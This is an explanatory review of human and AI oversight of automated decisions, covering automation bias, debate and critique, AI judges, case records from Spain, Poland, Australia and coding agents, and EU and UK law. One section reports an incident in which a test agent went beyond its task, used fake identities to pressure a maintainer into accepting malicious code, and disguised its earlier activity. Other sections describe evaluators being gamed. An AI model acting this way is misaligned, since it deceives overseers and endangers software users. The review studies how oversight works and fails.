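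Hiding the model's answer may not be enough to get independent verdicts. Recchia and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can guess that answer is already influenced by it. Someone judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals will usually know what it says about them, and may trust it because it is so capable at everything else.

An earlier, more hopeful study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who questioned a language model did better than both the model alone and people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the model. They suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

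### Debate and critique

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person judges between them. The judge cannot just defer to the AI, because the two models disagree. Researchers hope that true claims will be easier to defend than false ones, since each side can point out the other's mistakes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people in several set-ups. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. In the basic set-up, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3%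 to 57.6%. With a single adviser that defended an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise after debate is statistically significant, but scores started below chance and ended only about eight points above it. The reported percentages also imply fewer than 100 people in each of these two groups, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could be random variation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19, where debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

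Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several people who had read the same debate. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%, the highest of any method. When people discussed the debate as a group instead, accuracy stayed at about 62–63%, no better than majority voting without discussion.

In critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer or gathers material for checking it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten forms of this help. Raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, and an AI assistant searched the web for evidence. Raters over-relied on the assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had selected, they benefited where its verdict was right and did no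 worse where it was wrong. They still depended on the assistant's choice of evidence, but they had to reach their own verdict.

Jain and colleagues also used the assistant as a rater, and it was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. They measured its confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where it was least consistent, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts on those 280 sentences and the assistant's on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, or 91.3% when people also saw the evidence. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that suggested a verdict made them less accurate.

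Raters who read the same critique may also converge in their opinions. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a scientific paper based on one AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings could be this close by chance.

### Handing the evaluation to another model

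Developers increasingly let models rate other models, which is faster and cheaper than asking people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but they also found a bias towards the judging model's own answers. A model with this bias, if used as a rater in training, could reward answers that resemble its own over better ones.

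AI evaluators can also defer. In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao asked language models to look for security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code, with notes from an automatic code analyser. Each piece came in two versions, one with a known flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. Liu and Gao sometimes added a false assurance to the flawed version, for example that the code checked the length of a text when it did not. They sometimes added a false alarm to the fixed version, for example that this check was missing. They compared the effects of these false notes with those of true notes about the same operations, across 916 pairs of programs and eleven model configurations.

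False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a repeat with seven new models, false assurances again moved verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms did, by an average of 0.16 on the researchers' scale (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). This may be because a model can refute a false alarm by finding one line of code, but to refute a false assurance it must establish that the line is nowhere in the program.

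Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the gain disappeared on new data. Liu and Gao got better results by having the model check each note against the code in a separate request, then showing it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

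In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to coding and logic problems with help from a critic. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims without testing them. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings and needs more testing.

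Where the critic helped, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong approvals the more important error to reduce in training, because they teach the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right solution only withholds a reward.

Critics can also exploit a judge. In the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to argue against each solution. The solution's writer was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic with the remaining share. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. With a word limit on critiques, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the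 reward, and no longer fell as training continued.

### Whether a second model is an independent check

Models often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel of nine did. A developer can test a pair of models for this by taking cases where the first is known to be wrong and counting how often the second repeats its answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran this test on Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, and three language models that reason before they answer. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected the different designs to produce different mistakes. More expensive language models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

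Rao and Callison-Burch counted a verdict as an error when it differed from human raters' judgments, and they note that unstated conventions among the raters could explain some of the shared "errors". But *SLMJury* (2026) found the same problem in judging whether answers were correct. The best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

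Letting models confer can make their judgments less accurate. When Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of one model and required agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. When they did not require agreement, copies in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those in a wrong minority adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that combined different models and gave them different personas.

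Disagreement between different models can also be useful. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, asked an AI judge whether cryptocurrency adverts met a British rule that firms must deliver good outcomes for customers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 27% when the adverts contained reassuring lines such as "Client can absorb a total loss". On these adverts, a judge from another model family agreed with it barely more than chance would predict. A regulator could not have told from the disagreement which judge was right, but would have known that someone needed to check the judgments.

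A second model therefore works as a check when it is competent at the task, does not repeat the first model's known errors, and tests the first model's claims against the code, the source or other evidence. It also has to be kept out of the first model's training. Kenton and colleagues' rater became less reliable as the model learned to get high ratings from it, so a developer who rewards a model for an evaluator's high ratings needs a different measure of whether the model has improved.

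### When people can no longer judge the work

Many researchers expect that people will have to rely on AI evaluators anyway. Models already produce work that few people can check in the time available, such as summaries of very long documents or the record of everything a coding agent did over several hours. Kenton and colleagues expect that people may be unable to evaluate the output of slightly superhuman AI accurately, and they describe using each generation of models to judge the next as a natural way for development to proceed. AI raters are already more accurate than people on some tasks. Jain and colleagues' assistant was far more accurate than a typical human rater, and in the COVID-19 study AI judges with human-like personas scored 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. If a developer required a human verdict in every case, that verdict would often be either less accurate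 than the AI's or just the AI's verdict with a person's signature on it.

The reply is that people may rely on an AI evaluator only if evidence from outside the system supports doing so. Jain and colleagues used labels from skilled human raters to establish that their assistant was right 87.7% of the time and that its confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy. If one model rates another as reliable and no outside evidence supports either, the developer has learned only that the two agree.

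The outside evidence does not have to cover every case. If experts carefully check 300 randomly chosen verdicts and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the evaluator's error rate is below 1%. This holds only for cases like those in the sample. The cases change as a model learns what its evaluator accepts, so the experts would have to keep drawing new samples during training.

Oversight is harder when no expert can settle the right answer for even a sample of the work. Recchia and colleagues call this a dependency trap, because people most want AI's help where human judgment is unreliable, yet they need human judgment to know whether the help is reliable. Using another AI to check the work doesn't necessarily solve this. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studied AI judges that look for illegitimate shortcuts in solutions to science problems, and found that a judge misses them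 on problems it can't solve itself. A rule about who may approve an evaluation doesn't solve the problem either, since it gives that person authority to approve the evaluation but no evidence of whether it is correct.

Researchers get around this by testing evaluators on questions that experts can judge but laypeople cannot, as Recchia and colleagues did with law and surgery, or on mathematics and code with known answers. The main open question is whether success on these tasks carries over to research plans or policy advice. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for their own method. Some claims in those fields can still be tested without the model's help. For example, if a model recommends an experiment and predicts its result, people can run the experiment and compare the result with the prediction.

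## Records and case reports from systems in use

Laboratory tasks are short, while welfare offices, courts and software companies have records that cover years of real decisions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, describes oversight research as disconnected from practice because most of it uses artificial tasks or stays theoretical. Workplace records are also limited, because they usually show whether the reviewer followed the system but not whether the system was right.

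### Police officers and a risk score

Spain's interior ministry runs VioGén, which estimates the risk that a man will attack a woman again after she reports him for violence. A police officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five levels, which determines how much protection the woman gets. According to The Star's *an algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), women at the lower levels mainly receive follow-up calls, while those at the highest level can get 24-hour surveillance.

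*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reports that officers keep the computed level in 95% of cases. The ministry refused Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, access to the data, and Eticas took the figure from a 2014 publication that predates the current version of the form. Eticas concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and delegate their agency to the system.

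The 95% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion, because officers can raise a level but cannot lower it. An officer who thinks the level is too high has to leave it alone, and this is recorded as agreement. Officers also fill in the form that produces the score, so an officer who is worried about a woman may express that worry in the answers and then have no reason to override the result.

If officers agreed with VioGén more often under pressure, that would be better evidence of deference. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied on the scores more when the pandemic increased their workload, but it gives no figures, and the pandemic may also have changed the cases. Scarce resources may also discourage officers from raising a risk level. VioGén's designers set the thresholds between levels partly according to the resources available for protection, so raising a level takes up police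 time that is already short.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that since 2007 a series of cases VioGén rated as low-risk have ended in killings, and that some officers rely on the software blindly. The killings alone don't show how many officers do this. In 2021, 87% of the 69,469 active cases were at the two lowest risk levels, so some killings would probably have occurred among them even if the software and the officers had both ranked the cases well. To tell whether an officer missed something, an investigator would need to know what was in the file on the day of the assessment.

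### Clerks who distrusted the system and followed it

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and the roughly 30% of people in the third profile could expect very little. Clerks could reject the computed profile, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

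The clerks do not seem to have thought highly of the system, despite what looks like almost complete deference to it. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider a case in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A clerk in such an office could conclude that a profile was wrong and still leave it in place.

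Practice also varied between offices, which the national figure does not show. In many offices the computer's result was final, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. Some decisions were adjusted to suit the unemployed person. These adjustments need not have appeared in the override statistics, because clerks had to match people's spoken answers to fixed options (22 of them for the main obstacle to finding work) and could influence the profile through the options they chose.

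*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish scheme, criticises earlier research for concentrating on the mental limitations of reviewers. It identifies four kinds of influence on how staff supervised the system: policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology. Training clerks to recognise automation bias would have done little in an office whose manager had banned overrides.

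### What developers approve

Companies that make coding agents have far more detailed logs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action, such as running a command, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but careful users could approve just as many requests if nearly all the commands were safe. The log also omits requests that users have turned off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

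The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users pay more attention to them, but users also have more reasons to reject a plan, since a safe plan may still not be what they wanted. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Reviewing the plan closely and the commands with less care saves time, but it protects the user only if the agent follows the plan.

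Users can also oversee an agent by interrupting it, not only by approving its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often. A user who lets the agent run and stops it when something looks wrong may supervise it better than one who approves every step.

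Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command to find out what users miss. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic now uses in place of most permission requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

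Testers would have added little to the classifier. They caught six of the 116 commands it let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%), so they did worse on the commands where their review could have made a difference. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, with the same care, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

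Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people did much better. Participants who reviewed an agent's requests refused about 60% of the actions that overstepped its task, approving 96 of 238. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the gap between 14% and 60% is a reason not to treat either figure as a general rate.

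Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

### Bail judges whose overrides had measurable results

Researchers can use court records to link a decision to what happened afterwards. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Under the law there, judges are supposed to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. For each defendant, the judge receives a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and some facts that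 the algorithm does not use, such as details of the charges or signs of mental illness. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually takes less than five minutes.

These judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of the recommendations to detain one, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study. Angelova and colleagues asked whether the overrides improved the decisions.

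Comparing judges fairly with the algorithm is difficult for two reasons. A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at predicting it, and nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. To account for leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, they compare that decision with releasing the 80 whom the algorithm scores as least risky.

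To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning judges to cases almost at random. Defendants whom a strict judge would detain often come before a lenient judge who releases them, and the court then learns how they behave. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from the records of these released defendants to estimate how much misconduct would occur if judges released everyone below a given risk score.

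Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and in similar cases, so a court administrator could not have identified them from their override rates. The two groups also had similar amounts of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The groups differed mainly in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

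The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released fewer of the other defendants who came before them. Their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

For most of these judges, the results support Meehl's advice to depart from a formula only for a decisive fact that it cannot take into account. A ban on overrides would also have stopped the judges who improved on the algorithm from doing so, so a court that can measure each judge's results has reason to treat its judges differently. The estimates depend on the extrapolation, though they changed little when Angelova and colleagues tried other methods and definitions of misconduct. The finding also depends on the narrow legal aim of bail decisions. At sentencing, where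 a judge may pursue several aims, a departure from a risk score is not necessarily a mistaken prediction.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at an American child-welfare hotline whose screening tool sometimes displayed the wrong risk score because of a technical fault. The staff were often able to disregard the wrong scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in its summary of the study that this is more feasible when people have experience making the decisions without the tool.

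### When disagreeing is risky

Judges can have reasons to follow a recommendation other than its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's results are consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may bear all the blame for a later crime, but a judge who followed the advice can blame the algorithm.

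Elections test this explanation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. The algorithm had not become more accurate for those few weeks, so the most likely explanation is that the judges had more to lose by releasing someone who then committed a crime.

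### Three failures with a person present

Investigations can establish details that a log omits, such as what the reviewer saw and how long they had. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records to find overpayments. The tax records gave annual totals, which the scheme often spread evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without any income, averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. They would then appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

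Employees were formally responsible for validating the debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. An employee who stopped to ask for payslips would have fallen behind. Checking the sums would not have revealed the error, which was in the averaging. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

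In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit in a New York federal court, a lawyer researched a brief with ChatGPT and cited court decisions that did not exist. According to the court's sanctions order of June 2023, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and received the reply that it was and that the main legal databases contained it. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cited decisions. Two lawyers had therefore approved the brief, but neither had checked ChatGPT's output against an outside source.

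The plaintiff's lawyers had weeks to correct the mistake. The airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the decisions, and the judge ordered copies. By then an admission would have been embarrassing, so the plaintiff's lawyers filed extracts that ChatGPT had written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, and said the record would look quite different if they had admitted the mistake earlier.

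In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. The driver would have risked nothing by braking. The failure was inattention rather than deference, in a job that consisted of watching a system that rarely required intervention. The board also criticised Uber for not doing enough to ensure that its drivers watched the road.

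### A harmful change that a reviewer refused

Reviewers also stop serious harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent went far beyond its task and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project, where anyone can propose changes and maintainers decide which to accept. The agent created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the change.

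The maintainer was in a better position than a developer who approves an assistant's commands. The maintainer had little reason to trust the proposal, because it came from strangers with no record of good work. The maintainer could also refuse it and leave the project as it was, while a developer who refuses a command holds up their own work. Finally, the maintainer could read the proposed code instead of relying on the agent's description.

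Oversight inside AISI worked less well. The agents began taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July, but nobody was using monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. On 28 July general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters, so the incident does not show how agents behave in ordinary use. AISI found no real-world harm from the incident, but it warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

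### Why inquiries find failures and logs do not

Investigations usually begin because someone was harmed. Suppose reviewers handle 100,000 cases, the system is wrong in 1,000 of them, and the reviewers catch 900 of the errors. Those 900 rarely lead to an investigation because they harmed no one. Investigators who look into any of the other 100 will find that a reviewer was present and missed the error. They would find the same if the reviewers had caught none of the 1,000. Case reports can explain how a review failed, but someone who reads only these reports will think that review fails far more often than it does.

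Logs have the opposite fault. In the same example, the log counts the 100 missed errors as agreement, without marking them as failures. It also shows the same entry for a clerk who was afraid to object as for one who checked the case and agreed.

AISI's account avoids part of this problem because its staff reviewed all 122 runs of the test, not only the one that set off the alarm, and found unsanctioned actions in ten. An office that audits its closed cases at random would need a large sample if errors are rare. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 cases would contain only about one error that the reviewers had missed.

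### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer may catch fewer errors after several years of relying on the system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

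This study is the source of the 6% decline that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions. The drop is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original detection rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.5 points. Loss of skill is a plausible cause, since doctors used to an on-screen prompt may search less actively without one.

But the researchers did not assign centres or doctors to use AI at random, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. A change in workload or in the mix of patients could have lowered both later detection rates. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors' habits may have changed instead, which might be quicker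 to reverse.

Evidence from office work is weaker. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that heavier users of AI tools had lower critical-thinking scores.

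Both surveys questioned each person only once. People who think less critically may be more inclined to use AI, and someone who puts less thought into a routine email has not necessarily lost the ability to think. To show a loss, researchers would have to test the same people without AI before and after a long period of using it, and preferably compare them with similar people who had not used it.

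Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents weakens the abilities people need for oversight, because users have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and doubt what they read. They also report that experienced people rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their expertise, such as when a skilled developer works in an unfamiliar programming language.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that a better system can make oversight weaker because it takes over more of the work that keeps reviewers competent. Whether final decisions get worse depends on how much the system improves and how much the reviewers' skill declines. If the system's error rate falls from 5% to 2.5% while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 60%, uncaught errors stay at 1% of cases. If the reviewers' share falls only to 70%, uncaught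 errors drop to 0.75%, so decisions improve despite the loss of skill.

Newcomers may be more affected than experienced staff. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about later generations of plant operators. The article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI, and raises the question of when that lawyer loses the ability to sense that a clause is missing. A lawyer who starts out reviewing AI drafts may never develop that ability. The child-welfare staff who disregarded wrong scores had made the same kind of decisions before the tool arrived, and offices that hire people after that will have to give them this experience deliberately.

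## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Lawmakers have three main ways to keep human judgment in decisions that AI influences. They can forbid decisions made solely by a machine, require that a person be able to oversee the system, or reserve the decision for a particular profession. To compare these approaches, consider a hypothetical benefits officer in an EU country who, unlike DWP's staff, can see the fraud model's flags. The officer approves 200 flags a day and changes none. Each approval denies a claimant a payment. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the officer has 144 seconds per claimant.

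### Forbidding decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

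Employing someone just to press the button does not take a decision outside Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines they revised in 2018, Europe's data protection regulators wrote that an organisation cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement". Under their test, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies computed profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

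The benefits office would probably fail this test if some of the 200 flags were wrong, because the officer's approval made no difference to the claimants. It might still avoid a breach if national law allows it to automate such decisions, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a possible reason for such a law. But it would then have to give claimants the safeguards for automated decisions, which it may never have set up if it believed its officer was making the decisions.

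In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to Uber, which had dismissed several drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had made the decisions. The court ruled against Uber because the company had not shown that the employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic.

### A credit score that settles the loan

Sometimes the person making the decision uses a score produced by another company's system. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells this score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a broad outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the lending decisions.

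In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a consumer's credit score, the calculation is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to explain it because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

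The ruling makes the reviewer's state of mind less important. Suppose a bank employee reads every application carefully and agrees with nearly every low score because the scores are accurate. The employee has not deferred, but an applicant with a low score still has almost no chance of a loan. A high agreement rate can therefore be good evidence that the score determines the outcome, even though it is weak evidence that the reviewer deferred.

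The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the result depended on the German court's factual finding about refusals. A lender that refuses 60% of applicants with low scores would be a harder case. The ruling also concerned a score that one company produced and another used, so the argument about a gap in protection is weaker where a benefits office runs its own model and can explain it.

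The CJEU also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. This matters for the benefits office because claimants may not know that a model flagged them.

### Looser rules in Britain, and perhaps in the EU

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

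The Act also allows most automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them state their view, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the officer with 200 flags worked in Britain, the lack of real review would not necessarily be a breach. But the office would break the rule if it counted the officer's approval as a human decision and so gave claimants none of these safeguards.

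The EU may also loosen its rule. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a pending proposal called the Digital Omnibus would change Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. In March, the digital-rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. The Council announced the member states' negotiating position in October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will next negotiate with the other EU institutions, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until they agree on a new text.

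### Requiring that a person be able to oversee the system

The EU's AI Act instead allows a high-risk AI system to influence or make decisions, but requires that people be able to oversee it. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

The central provision is *Article 14* of the EU AI Act. It requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay alert to automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

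The organisation using the system (the "deployer" in the Act) has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell people when a system of the kind used for hiring or benefits helps make decisions about them. The provider of the fraud model would therefore have to make it possible to override a flag, and the benefits office would have to ensure that the officer has the support to do so.

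The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 4% will get past both. But if both trust the system, or are fooled by the same lookalikes, the second person adds little. The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match can be especially harmful in their work. Article 26 separately forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded footage.

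None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as benefits and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An amending law that took effect in July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The law didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened a related duty on training, so that organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

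### Writing a psychological bias into law

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They could not find out why lawmakers chose only automation bias. The European Parliament had cited experiments showing that people may trust AI over their own judgment, but the final Act does not explain the research.

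Article 14's wording on automation bias requires only that the officer be aware of the bias, so a provider might try to comply by showing a warning at login. This would probably do little, since the experiments described earlier found that instructions and training did not prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning is not enough because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, which means providers need measures that reduce overreliance.

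Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch between the duty and the causes of the problem. Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias only on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. But the benefits office sets the workload of 200 flags a day and decides what happens to officers who override them. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could close this gap by reading Article 26's requirement of training and support as including measures against automation bias.

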